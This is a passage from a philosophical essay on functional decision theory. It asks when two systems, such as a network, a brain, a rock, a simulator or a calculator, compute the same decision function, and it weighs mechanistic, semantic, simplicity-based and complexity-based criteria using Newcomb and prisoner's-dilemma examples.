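Researchers can settle the factual part of this disagreement by checking whether the first-layer activations form a disc. But whether sharing the plan of overlapping groups is enough for two networks to run "the same algorithm" depends on how finely we choose to distinguish algorithms, and observation can't make that choice for us. The same choice comes up when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues discuss a fourth design, whose first-layer activations form a doughnut-like surface instead of a disc. They treat this as another case of the same structure, because a disc is a flattened version of that surface.

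### Restricting the mapping

Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should allow only linear mappings, at least when they have reason to think a network stores information linearly. But some of the same researchers have since found that linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No connections lead out of this unit, so the model's outputs stay the same.

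Suppose a mapping picks out a direction halfway between the new unit and the direction that makes verbs plural. If we swap activations along it, from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb can change from "is" to "are". The model then passes the test for an algorithm that gives women plural verbs, although it has never given them plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in real trained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an account of how a network works to be correct.

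We could delete the extra unit from the imagined model without changing any output, so the model's choice of verb doesn't depend on that unit. The test misses this fact. For the XOR network, nobody has pointed to a comparable fact that favours one of a circuit's hundreds of labellings over the rest. The experiments show that passing interchange interventions doesn't establish which algorithm a network runs. They don't show that there are no facts about algorithms, and they leave open whether there is always one best description of a network's steps.

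Researchers could also compare two networks directly, which is closer to what Fiona needs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. The test measures how similar the networks' internal representations are, and it worked well on a simple task where the right answer was already clear. But researchers would still have to decide how similar the representations must be for the networks to count as running the same algorithm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

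### When some of the parts are hidden

Nobody can run these tests on a whole living brain, since researchers are far from being able to record and alter its activity at will, as Geiger and colleagues point out. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) illustrates the problem with two artificial networks that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. Signals travel in loops in one network and only forward in the other. Researchers cannot tell them apart by recording only inputs and outputs, however many trials they run. If they also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and recording all four units reduces the number to about four. But when several units stay hidden, even unlimited recordings can leave part of the mechanism undetermined.

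Fiona is in a worse position with Nadia, because she sees only what Nadia does. This limits what Fiona can know, but it doesn't imply that there is no fact about how Nadia decides. Fiona could learn more about Nadia's steps from better recordings, but she would still have to choose the level of detail at which to describe them.

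## Can mechanism or meaning settle what a physical system computes?

Recordings show what the parts of a network or a brain do, but many philosophers think a system needs something more to count as computing. On the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini developed, a system computes only if its function is to compute. On the semantic account, which Shagrir and Sprevak defend, it computes only if its states represent something. Fiona might be able to use either condition to determine which things compute her decision function, without the answer depending on who reads the symbols.

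### What a machine is for

A mechanism, in Piccinini's sense, is a system of organized parts that each have a job. (Philosophers call this job a function, but that word has another meaning here.) A computing mechanism has the job of transforming states by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what the states are made of. For example, "give a high output only if both inputs are high" could be a rule for voltages, water pressures or the positions of levers. A stomach has a job too, but digestion depends on the chemistry of food, so a stomach doesn't compute.

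The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains that this excludes rocks because their parts have no functions to perform. This also seems to exclude Chalmers's clock and dial, unless someone builds them to compute. It includes the computer with virtual memory, which was a problem for Chalmers's rule of one region per part, because engineers designed that computer to track values as they move.

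The mechanistic account also allows for a machine to compute incorrectly. Suppose the predictor's simulation misfires and prints "two boxes" for a Fiona who takes one. On a purely causal account, the machine correctly computed some other function on that run, whereas on the mechanistic account it was supposed to compute Fiona's function and failed. The mechanistic account suits FDT, because the arrow in Fiona's graph can stay and the 1% error rate measures how often the machine fails. It also covers the calculator with an eight-digit display, which was built to add but sometimes can't.

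*The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), by Neal Anderson and Piccinini, proposes a further condition, which does not mention jobs. According to their *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, a system's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they are mapped to. Putnam's rock seems to fail this condition. His mapping groups s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A, so someone who learns that the rock is in s3 can tell that the run has reached its third step, which they could not tell from learning only that the automaton is in A. *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (Kersten 2026) reports that the book also uses the condition against an argument that builds on Chalmers's automata. But Anderson and Piccinini add jobs to this account to explain cognition, so where a brain's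 job comes from still matters for Fiona.

### An agent with no history

A calculator's function comes from the people who design and use it. Brains have no designers, so philosophers derive brains' functions from evolution, learning or present dispositions. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, choose selection, which can work over many generations or within one lifetime. They imagine a species of plankton with a system that turns light into movement and another part that uses what this system computes. Half the population drifts to a new environment, where that part no longer uses the computation. Fresco and colleagues accept that the light system computes in the old environment but not in the new one, although nothing in the plankton has physically changed.

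They also accept a stranger consequence. Suppose an exact duplicate of some evolved part appears inside a plankton by chance and starts to use the light system's output. This doesn't make it the light system's job to serve the new part. The light system can gain that job only later, if the arrangement keeps helping the plankton survive.

We can extend this to a whole agent by supposing that chance assembles a physical duplicate of Fiona, memories included, and that the duplicate is the other player in her prisoner's dilemma. If jobs require a history, the duplicate's brain computes nothing, because it has no history yet. Fiona's graph then has no arrow to the duplicate's act, so she should defect. But the duplicate matches her atom for atom and will presumably defect too, so each will get $1,000 when they could have had $1,000,000. FDT would also have no advice for the duplicate, because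 she has no decision function whose output she could set.

Proponents of FDT should therefore reject any account on which a system's job depends on its past. They could instead define a system's job by what the system is now disposed to do, which would count the duplicate as Fiona's twin. But that account would rely mostly on facts about what the system would do in other circumstances, which Chalmers's condition already covered.

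### One gate, two logical operations

Even a device with an obvious purpose can seem to compute two functions. Fresco and colleagues describe an electronic gate that outputs a high voltage (5 to 9 volts) when both inputs are high and a low voltage (1 to 4 volts) otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
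| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the table for AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fourth is the table for OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. On the semantic account, whether a particular machine computes AND or OR depends on what its voltages represent.

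Some mechanists reply that the gate performs the same computation under either label, because it does the same thing to voltages. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir attribute this view to Joe Dewhurst in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Dewhurst grants that the gate is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until its voltages represent something, but denies that this affects which computation it performs. Piccinini similarly calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver", in a passage that Fresco and colleagues quote.

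Relabelling can turn addition into multiplication. Suppose a machine turns 1 and 2 into 3, and someone reads each number x on it as 2 to the power x. Under that reading, the same machine turns 2 and 4 into 8. Slide rules work on this principle. The user adds two lengths, and the total gives the product because the marks follow a logarithmic scale.

The mechanists' reply is compatible with FDT. If Nadia's brain used low voltages wherever Fiona's used high ones, and her nerves and muscles were wired to match, she would still act as Fiona does. In Newcomb's problem too, relabelling the simulation did not change Fiona's expected values as long as the same physical events filled the box.

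Mechanists can also point out that MacAskill's foreign calculator and an ordinary one can behave differently in the same circuit, however people read the minus sign. Suppose we wire each calculator's display back to its own keys, and have it add 1 and 1, then add 1 to the result. The ordinary calculator shows 2 and then 3. The foreign one shows –2, takes that as its next input, works out –1 and shows 1. If it differed from the ordinary calculator only in notation, it would have ended on –3.

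But people read MacAskill's calculator, which isn't wired to itself, so on both accounts what it computes depends on those people. If the makers built it for customers who read the sign on a display in reverse, its job is to add, and its display stands for the sum. That is an objective fact, but one about the customers. Nobody reads the signals in Fiona's brain, so their jobs or meanings would have to come from something else.

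### Labels and groupings

The two descriptions of the gate sort voltages into the same two groups and differ only in how they label them. Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that philosophers have confused this indeterminacy about labels with indeterminacy about how to group the physical states. They describe a circuit whose voltages can be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise.

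The circuit computes XOR if we count only high voltages as 1, and OR if we count both medium and high voltages as 1. Relabelling 0 and 1 can't turn one function into the other, because OR gives the same output for three of its four pairs of inputs, while XOR gives each output for two pairs.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues suggest that triviality arguments, such as Putnam's, are the extreme case of freedom in grouping. Unlimited freedom in labelling leads to what they call deviant encodings, in which a simple machine appears to solve a very hard problem because the reader's code performs the computation. MacAskill's minus sign is a mild case of freedom in labelling.

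For FDT, grouping is the more serious problem. Suppose Fiona and Nadia each have a three-range circuit as the last stage of their deliberation, and each circuit receives one high input and one low input. Fiona's hand presses "cooperate" if her circuit's output is medium or high, while Nadia's hand does so only if her circuit's output is high. If we describe the circuits using all three ranges, they compute the same function, so Fiona's graph has arrows from that function to both her act and Nadia's.

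| Output that Fiona supposes | Fiona | Nadia | Fiona's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | cooperates | cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | cooperates | defects | $0 |
| Low | defects | defects | $1,000 |

A high output is best, so FDT recommends cooperating. But we could also sort the voltages in the same wires by what each woman's hand does with them. Fiona's circuit then computes OR and Nadia's computes XOR. These are different functions, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's definition neither woman's act depends on the other's function, and Fiona should defect to gain $1,000.

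Piccinini would probably use all three voltage ranges, because he thinks a computing system usually performs the task that uses every distinction among its inputs and outputs. Fresco and colleagues doubt this. Their plankton has two light sensors. It drifts if both are dark, swims upward if both are in bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. They argue that its light system computes AND when the plankton is looking for food near the surface, because only upward movement helps, and OR when it is escaping competitors, because any movement will do. By the same reasoning, Fiona's circuit computes OR, because her hand treats medium and high voltages alike. Shagrir would probably agree, because the output represents cooperating or defecting and nothing in between. Fiona would therefore get different advice about the same circuit depending on which account she used.

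A defender of FDT might prefer the three-range description because only that description predicts what both women do. This is a good reason, but it comes from Fiona's problem, not from the circuit's job or what its states represent. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a system. If they are right, a scientist may have grounds for choosing one grouping to explain Fiona's choice. But Fiona wants to know what else varies with her choice, and a different grouping may be best for that purpose.

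Choosing a grain also means choosing which physical states to group together. In another circuit that Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe, the output voltage is the product of the input voltages. If we keep the exact values, the circuit multiplies, and if we sort them into high and low, it is an AND or an OR gate. To say that Nadia computes Fiona's decision function, we have to group the states of a brain that remembers when the friends met with the states of one that doesn't. The mechanistic account doesn't settle whether to do this, because both brains have the job of choosing in light of their owners' beliefs whether or not we ignore the date. The semantic account distinguishes Fiona, whose memory represents a date, from Nadia, who has no such memory, but it doesn't settle whether this difference belongs in a description of how they choose.

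### What the states stand for

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, requires three things of a computing system. It must implement some formal structure, such as an automaton. Some of its physical quantities must represent things outside that structure. And its inputs and outputs must preserve relations among the things they represent, as a calculator's do when it displays the sum of the numbers entered. On this view, rocks don't compute because they represent nothing. The three-range circuit implements several functions at once, but typically computes only one of them, which is determined by what its physical quantities represent.

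This account supplies the restriction on inputs that FDT needed in the US economy case. Part of the economy might have the same causal structure as Fiona's deliberation, but prices don't represent two boxes and a predictor, so Shagrir could deny that that part computes her function. The distant calculators still pass this semantic test because each represents numbers to its own users, whereas they would fail a test that required a causal connection.

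But meaning can distinguish systems that FDT must treat as computing the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical thinkers. One lives among water and the other among a different liquid that looks the same, so their matching symbols stand for different substances. Externalists about computation hold that the two are in different computational states. Suppose these thinkers play a prisoner's dilemma for barrels of what each calls "water". If externalists are right, the thinkers compute different functions, and FDT recommends that each defect against a physical duplicate. Even ordinary twins might differ in this way, because the "I" in each twin's thought "I should cooperate" stands for a different woman.

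Egan avoids this problem by identifying computations through their mathematical content, such as numbers or truth values, which is the same in physical duplicates. Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that one can assign different mathematical contents to the same physical states, as the gate showed. He thinks ordinary content, such as what a sensor detects, must determine which one applies. But Egan regards ordinary content as a gloss, useful for explanation but not a real property of the system. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan writes that if Shagrir were right, the description of the computation would be partly a gloss too.

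That result would help MacAskill. If people assign contents to a system because doing so is useful, and those contents determine which function it computes, then Fiona's graph depends on what someone found useful. To avoid this, a semantic account needs objective meanings, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any and where they would come from. Schweizer thinks the semantic approach is a step backwards for this reason. The mathematical theory of computation is precise and lets a person carry out a procedure without knowing what the symbols mean, whereas nobody has given a satisfactory scientific definition of representation.

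### Computing a choice and representing it

FDT still involves representation, because of the predictor. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the prediction subjunctively depends on Fiona's function only if the predictor computes that function. They grant that the predictor merely represents it, but they still draw an arrow from the function to the prediction.

If the predictor runs a simulation on a computer, the computer does seem to compute Fiona's function. Alan Turing showed that a universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine by following an encoded description of it. Let u be the function that the universal machine computes, c the code for Fiona's procedure, and f her decision function. Then u(c, x) = f(x) for every input x. With c fixed in its memory, the computer returns whatever Fiona's function returns. The predictor installed c for that purpose, so on the mechanistic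 account the computer now has the job of computing f.

The semantic account makes it harder to say that Fiona and the simulation compute the same function. Fiona's thoughts are about boxes, while the simulation's states are about Fiona's thoughts. Someone who identifies computations by ordinary content would have to say that the two compute different functions, even if they match perfectly.

Fiona's side of the match is also in doubt. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, argues that signalling in the brain depends on its physical medium much more than Piccinini assumes. If so, a human brain may not compute at all in Piccinini's sense. The predictor's computer would then compute a function that correctly describes what Fiona does, but she would not compute it herself, just as a storm does not compute the function a weather model computes to describe it. Such a discovery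 about nerve cells would leave every forecast the same, so it is hard to believe that it should change FDT's advice.

Other predictors don't run anything. One such predictor might reason that Fiona follows FDT, that FDT recommends one box here, and that Fiona will therefore take one box. This predictor has reached a conclusion about the output of Fiona's function without computing it, much as someone can know that a long product ends in 0 because one of the factors does. Yet the prediction seems to depend on Fiona's function, because the predictor would have predicted both boxes if FDT had recommended both.

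It therefore seems that Yudkowsky and Soares should drop the requirement that both systems compute the same function, and instead ask whether a prediction follows from an accurate representation of the agent's function. They would then no longer need a theory of when two things run the same algorithm, at least for predictors, but they would have to say what makes something a representation of Fiona's function rather than evidence about her choice.

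A prediction based on a model of the agent can differ only slightly from one based on statistics. Suppose that one predictor writes "readers of Yudkowsky and Soares take one box" because she has followed their argument, and another writes the same words because she has counted 1,000 such readers. Both notes are 99% reliable. The first rests on a model of how Fiona decides, so Fiona should draw the arrow and take one box. If the second is only a statistic, it gives her a reason to take both. But if FDT had recommended both boxes, many of the readers in the sample would have taken both, and the count would have been different. The second note therefore also depends on Fiona's function if and only if those readers were computing it too.

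## Can simplicity or computing cost rule out contrived descriptions?

The mapping from a rock to Fiona's deliberation, like the unrestricted mappings in the network experiments, does the computing itself. So we could also exclude the rock by examining the mapping, rather than the system's job or what its states represent. If the mapping is as long as the computation, or takes as much work to use, the system contributes nothing.

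Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She works in several steps, but she knows 7 × 8 by heart. If she had memorized every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she could look up 62,451 without calculating. A program that consists of such a table has "packed all of the actual computation in its code". Putnam's mapping is also a table of this kind, which pairs the states of a rock with the states of a program.

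### The length of a mapping

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treats an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of functions. The first maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the second maps each input to the machine to something a person could do to the system, such as pressing a key. Like Chalmers, Millhouse requires the system to match what the machine would have done in other circumstances. He then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces each one.

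Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps and each step produces one bit. Reading these bits off a rock requires a table of 1,000 one-bit entries, one for each of the rock's successive conditions. Reading them off a computer that runs the computation requires only a decoder that specifies where the current bit is and which voltage means 1. If the decoder takes 50 bits, the computer's mapping is one-twentieth as long as the rock's.

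But the table may not be the shortest mapping for the rock. If the shortest program that generates the same 1,000 bits is 400 bits long, we can put that program in the mapping instead and run it for as many steps as the rock has gone through, which shrinks the mapping to about 400 bits. The mapping can't get much shorter, because the rock supplies only a count of steps, so a shorter mapping would be a shorter program for the same bits. It is therefore more useful to compare the mapping with the computation. Millhouse's *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) explains that the criterion discounts an interpretation's length by the complexity of the machine.

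| Shortest program for the computation | Rock's mapping | Computer's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | 50 bits |
| 400 bits | about 400 bits | 50 bits |
| 20 bits | about 20 bits | 50 bits |

This rock already fails Millhouse's condition about other circumstances, but Chalmers's clock and dial can meet it. Their mapping would have to contain a program that takes the dial setting as input, so it would again be about as long as the computation. Computers with virtual memory, which were a problem for Chalmers's own rule against such objects, may still pass. Joslin had argued that features like virtual memory make the mappings for ordinary computers very complicated, but Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates this. A computer records where it has moved each value, and a short decoder can use that record.

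The criterion also helps rule out the US economy. It requires a short rule for turning a description of Fiona's situation into changes in the system, and such a rule is unlikely to exist for prices. A calculator from a distant civilization meets the criterion, because a short list of its numerals is enough to use it.

But the last row of the table is a problem for FDT. A computation that takes only 20 bits to describe takes fewer bits to write down than to find in a computer, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the computer to the rock. Soares suggested that two players in a prisoner's dilemma might share only a small, abstract calculation: we reason alike, a million is more than a thousand, so cooperate. The mapping needed to find that calculation in a brain's cells would probably be much longer than the calculation itself. The criterion therefore works badly for the small piece of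 reasoning that two players might share, although it works well for whole minds, which they are unlikely to share.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

It is also unclear how much shorter a mapping must be than the computation. Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree and considers ways of adding a threshold, but does not endorse one. However, Fiona's graph either has an arrow to the simulation or doesn't.

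An older proposal avoids thresholds by giving every computation a weight. It comes from anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from being the particular observers they are. Wei Dai suggested it, and Hal Finney developed it on a mailing list. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* starts from the universal distribution, in which the weight of a pattern of information is the probability that a general-purpose computer running a random program would output it. A pattern whose shortest program is k bits long has a weight of roughly 1/2^k.

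Finney expects that most of the weight of an observer like us comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe from its laws, and the other finds the observer in it. A program whose parts are n and m bits long contributes 1/2^(n+m). For a rock and a computer in the same universe, n is the same. If m is 1,000 for the rock and 50 for the computer, the computer contributes 2^950 (about 10^286) times as much, which makes the rock negligible without any need for a cut-off.

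These weights were meant to measure how prominent an observer is among all possible observers, but Fiona wants to know whether the prediction varies with her choice. In *Re: Is the universe computable* (2004), Finney accepts that an object can add weight to a computation by making it easier to find, and that destroying the object removes the extra weight. A signpost beside the predictor's computer could therefore add weight to its computation without changing what the computer prints or how much money is in box B.

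Fiona could still use the weights as her credence q that another player computes her function. Suppose finding her function in the other player takes k more bits than finding it in her own brain, and she sets q to 1/2^k. With the twin payoffs, cooperating is better if q exceeds 0.001, so she cooperates if k is nine (q is about 0.00195) and defects if k is ten (q is about 0.00098). Two letters of ordinary computer text take sixteen bits, so her choice could depend on a trivial detail of how someone wrote the program. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai eventually gave up this approach to anthropics for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.

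### Shorter in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but a standard theorem shows that changing from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always attach a translator. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) worries that this limit isn't enough, because one choice of computer might give more weight to a coin landing heads and another to its landing tails, and they can't both be right. Finney hopes that one computer will someday prove to be the natural standard, but admits that this may sound unlikely. He also points out that no program can calculate the weights exactly.

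A critic could use this freedom to design a language in which a single symbol stands for the rock's whole table, which would make the rock's mapping very short. But the table would then be part of the language, and anyone translating the mapping into an ordinary language would have to write the table out. A defender of FDT can reasonably insist on a language that nobody designed with the rock in mind. If the computation takes a million bits to describe and the translators between such languages take a few thousand, the rock will fail the simplicity test in all of them.

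If one description of Nadia is only ten bits shorter than another, a change of language can make the other one shorter. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, raises a more general doubt about whether simpler models predict new cases better, as scientists often expect. Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of a model's form, that success in new cases is a property of its function, and that any correlation between them depends on interpretation. MacAskill could make a similar complaint about mappings. People who disagree about which interpretation is simplest would first have to agree on a language, and choosing a language is itself a choice about how to read symbols.

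### Chess moves from a waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson measures computational work instead of the length of a description. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. The laws of physics take each possible initial state of the waterfall to a different final state, so we can label each initial state with a chess position and its final state with a good move from that position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays good chess, and it would also have given good moves from other positions.

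To use the waterfall to choose a chess move, someone would need an efficient procedure for turning a position into an initial state, and another for reading a move off the final state. Aaronson thinks these procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, and that needs similar amounts of time and memory. If the conjecture is true, there is an objective sense in which the waterfall's behaviour has nothing to do with chess.

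The same test separates the rock from the predictor's simulation, because reading Fiona's choice off the printout takes almost no work. The test also handles the minus sign on MacAskill's foreign calculator. Anyone can reverse it with almost no work, so both calculators are equally useful for sums.

The amount of computation also depends less on the choice of language than description length does. Šekrst and Skansi mention the thesis that a problem's running times on different kinds of computer are polynomially related, so a task that takes n steps on one might take n² or n³ on another. But the amount of computation still depends on how the inputs and outputs are encoded. Aaronson points out that if every number were written as a list of its prime factors, finding the factors would take no work. He replies that every computational problem comes with a commitment to some encoding, and that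 an encoding that already contained the chess moves would change the problem.

We also need a cut-off for how much work the person reading the system may do. Computer scientists need one when they compare problems that are all fairly easy. If the procedure for translating one problem into another is powerful enough to solve both, every easy problem counts as equivalent to every other. They therefore restrict the procedure, often to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson recommends the same approach to philosophers. In his view, a claim that two computations are equivalent means something only if we can show it with methods too weak to do either computation.

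This rule works better for chess than for addition. Someone adding two long numbers digit by digit needs to remember only the current position and whether to carry, so a translator with logarithmic memory can add without help. By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators contribute no more to a sum than a waterfall does. We could require a weaker translator, which Aaronson says usually suffices in practice, but then the right restriction would depend on the task.

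FDT also applies the test to the single question of what Fiona's function returns on her present input. Anyone can store a single answer, so it makes little sense to ask how hard the question is. Aaronson discusses a related difficulty about knowledge. Asking whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of the hard problem of telling whether a large number is composite, but also of the easy problem of telling whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. To measure the work a machine saves, we have to put the question in a family of similar questions, and there may be several to choose from.

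### Which programs does the universe run?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) presents a formal theory of which programs a universe runs. It aims to describe an agent who has to locate herself in a physical world whose laws don't mention her. Each of her hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of all possible programs. She can be uncertain about the outputs as well as the physical state, because nobody knows what every program returns.

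We can adapt a commenter's toy example to Fiona's case. Let f be the output of her function on her present input, and suppose that she has not ruled out the following combinations.

| System | If f is "one box" | If f is "two boxes" | What actually happens | Values of f that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It prints "one box" | It prints "two boxes" | It prints "one box" | "One box" |
| Rock | It ends at 20 degrees | It ends at 20 degrees | It ends at 20 degrees | Both |

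Once the simulation has printed "one box", only one value of f fits the physical facts. Kosoy and Appel would say this value is physically manifest, meaning roughly that the universe has run the program. The rock's temperature fits either value, so it gives no reason to say the rock ran the program. Kosoy and Appel call the operation that turns a joint belief into a belief about manifest facts the bridge transform.

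The method fails if Fiona starts out certain that f is "one box". The column for "two boxes" then disappears, the rock's temperature fits only "one box", and the rock also counts as having run her function. Kosoy says in a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that ordinary probabilities cause the same problem, with nearly every program running all the time. The universe would always count as running 2 + 2, for example. So the agent must leave some outputs open without assigning them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism represents this uncertainty with sets of probability-like distributions whose weights need not add up to 1.

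How anyone reads the simulation's output doesn't matter in this theory, since French labels would give the same result. But the result does depend on Fiona's beliefs about which physical facts go with which values of f. A critic could propose a hypothesis on which the rock would have been a degree warmer if f had been "two boxes", and the rock would then count as running her function. Kosoy and Appel's agent would give such a hypothesis little weight because her prior favours simple ones. The choice of language therefore matters here too, and Kosoy calls finding the right prior "a big open problem". Someone applying FDT would still have to supply the joint belief, which plays the same role as the graph in equation (4).

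The theory also restricts what such an agent can want. She must consider it at least as good for more programs to run as for fewer. Kosoy's example is a selfish agent who can experience only a red room or a green one. For her, experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing either alone, and experiencing neither must be the worst outcome. It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst thing that could happen, and that nobody could rationally prefer death to even the worst life. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who do have such preferences, Kosoy answered that she didn't know. In a review about a year later, she reported no new problems but still considered this the strongest objection, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

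### The forgotten date

All these proposals give a reason to exclude the rock. Fiona's difficulty with Nadia is different, because no description of either woman needs to be contrived, whichever of the four grains it uses and whether or not it includes the year they met.

If only the length of the mapping mattered, the coarsest description would usually be best, because specifying which button Nadia presses takes far fewer bits than specifying how her brain weighs her reasons. But if only the act mattered, Fiona would compute the same function as the man who cooperates with everybody. Millhouse's discount prevents this by allowing a longer mapping for a more complex machine. For example, a 2,000-bit mapping to a machine that takes 100,000 bits to describe does better than a 20-bit mapping to a machine that takes 10 bits. Yet adding one date changes the mapping and the machine by only a few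 bits, so descriptions of Fiona with and without the date would do almost equally well. Only the description without the date also fits Nadia.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent locates herself by asking on which inputs the universe runs her source code. Source code is the finest-grained way to identify what an agent runs, and by that standard Nadia and Fiona run different programs. Kosoy notes that the outputs of different programs can be connected, so a hypothesis could still link Nadia's choice to Fiona's. But whoever writes the hypothesis must already have decided whether the date matters.

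Measuring the computation required gives a better answer for this one dilemma. Someone who knows how Nadia would choose in a prisoner's dilemma, for any payoffs, also knows how Fiona would choose, without further calculation. For that family of questions, Nadia is effectively Fiona's twin. If the family also includes questions about when to celebrate twenty years of friendship, Nadia's answers have to be corrected from Fiona's memory. Fiona therefore has to choose a family of questions to decide whether Nadia computes her function, and the obvious way to choose one is to look at the problem she faces.

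## Can the decision problem itself pick out the right description?

The payoffs in Fiona's game with Nadia depend on which button each woman presses. The year they met can affect the payoffs only by affecting which button one of them presses, so Fiona may be able to leave it out of her description. A reader of MacAskill's critique suggested in 2019 that the decision problem should determine which description to use. In July 2026 a defender of FDT turned this idea into a procedure, pragmatic FDT, which doesn't use a definition of "the same algorithm". In this procedure, Fiona looks for a correspondence between her decision process and some other part of the world, checks that it holds, and acts on it if she can gain from it.

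### Four steps

The procedure starts from CDT and departs from it only when there is something to gain.

1. Fiona works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. This is her default.
2. She looks for isomorphisms that probably hold between her decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the decision function that would serve her best, supposing that the other process has whatever function corresponds to hers. She weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism holds. If it doesn't, the world behaves as CDT's model predicts.
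4. An isomorphism is usable ("exploitable") if the best function under it is worth more than the default. She acts on the usable isomorphism with the highest expected value, or takes the default if there is none.

Let f be Fiona's decision function and g the function that describes the other process. Let φ be a reversible relabelling that turns her inputs into the other's inputs and her outputs into the other's outputs. The two functions are isomorphic if

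g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every input x that φ covers.

We can also write this as g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. To find the other process's output, we translate its input into Fiona's terms, apply her function, and translate the answer back. For MacAskill's foreign calculator, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers.

The relabelling works on classes of inputs and outputs, so every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input. It may also be partial, leaving some inputs and outputs unmatched. For example, one calculator may have a key that the other lacks, and smashing the first calculator corresponds to nothing the second does. If Fiona faces an exact copy of herself, she could match every detail of her thoughts with the copy's, but she only needs their choices to match, with both cooperating or both defecting.

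In Nadia's case, φ can cover two-button games with various payoffs and leave out questions about anniversaries. If the women press matching buttons in all those games, the isomorphism holds and the forgotten date doesn't matter. But φ has to include some games in which Fiona would defect, such as one that pays both players more if both defect, or the man who cooperates with everybody would satisfy the formula too. He fails once φ includes such a game, because no reversible relabelling can match his one act with both of Fiona's.

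### A simulator, a father and an imperfect copy

In Newcomb's problem with a simulator, the isomorphism φ pairs each of Fiona's acts with the label that the simulation prints. Let q be the probability that φ holds, and let p be her probability that box B is full if it doesn't. Taking one box is worth q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000. Her default is to take both boxes, which is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 under CDT.

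| p | Default (both boxes) | One box, if the isomorphism certainly holds | One box is worth more if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $11,000 | $990,000 | about 0.001 |
| 0.5 | $501,000 | $990,000 | about 0.002 |
| 0.99 | $991,000 | $990,000 | never |

This makes the advice unstable, as it was for the CDT agent in Damascus. If Fiona expects to take both boxes, she thinks the predictor foresaw it, so p is 0.01 and she switches to one box. Once she expects to take one box, p rises to 0.99, the default looks better by $1,000, and she switches back.

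The instability arises because step 4 uses the default's value under CDT's model, even if the isomorphism almost certainly holds. Fiona can remove it by valuing both acts under both possibilities. Taking both boxes is worth $11,000 if the isomorphism holds and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if it doesn't. In expectation, taking one box is better by q × $980,000 − $1,000, whatever p is, so she takes one box if q exceeds 1/980.

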